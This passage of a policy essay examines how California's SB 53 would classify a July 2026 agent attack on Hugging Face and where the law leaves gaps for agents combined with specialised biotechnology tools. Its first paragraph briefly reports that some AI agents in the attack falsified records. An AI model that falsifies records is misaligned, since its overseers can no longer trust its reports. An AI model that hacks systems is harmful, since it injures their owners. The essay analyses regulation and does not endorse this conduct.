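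The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported injuries and far less than a billion dollars of damage, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind. Some of the agents did falsify records, and the test was about hacking rather than deception. Whether they materially increased the risk of a catastrophe is a matter of opinion, and the developer makes the first judgment. Ideally, a law meant to give early warning would leave no doubt about whether it covers this attack, which is the clearest warning so far.

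The most serious gap may be the combination of a general-purpose agent and a specialised tool. Suppose a novice has an agent run the biotechnology company's model and explain the results. If the agent is a frontier model, SB 53 requires its developer to assess catastrophic risks of this sort, at least if the developer is large. When a frontier model causes harm in combination with other software, the law exempts that harm only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. The biotechnology company has no duties under the law, although it supplied the dangerous ability. If the novice instead uses a smaller open-weight agent, trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 covers neither the agent's developer nor the biotechnology company.

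California's legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.
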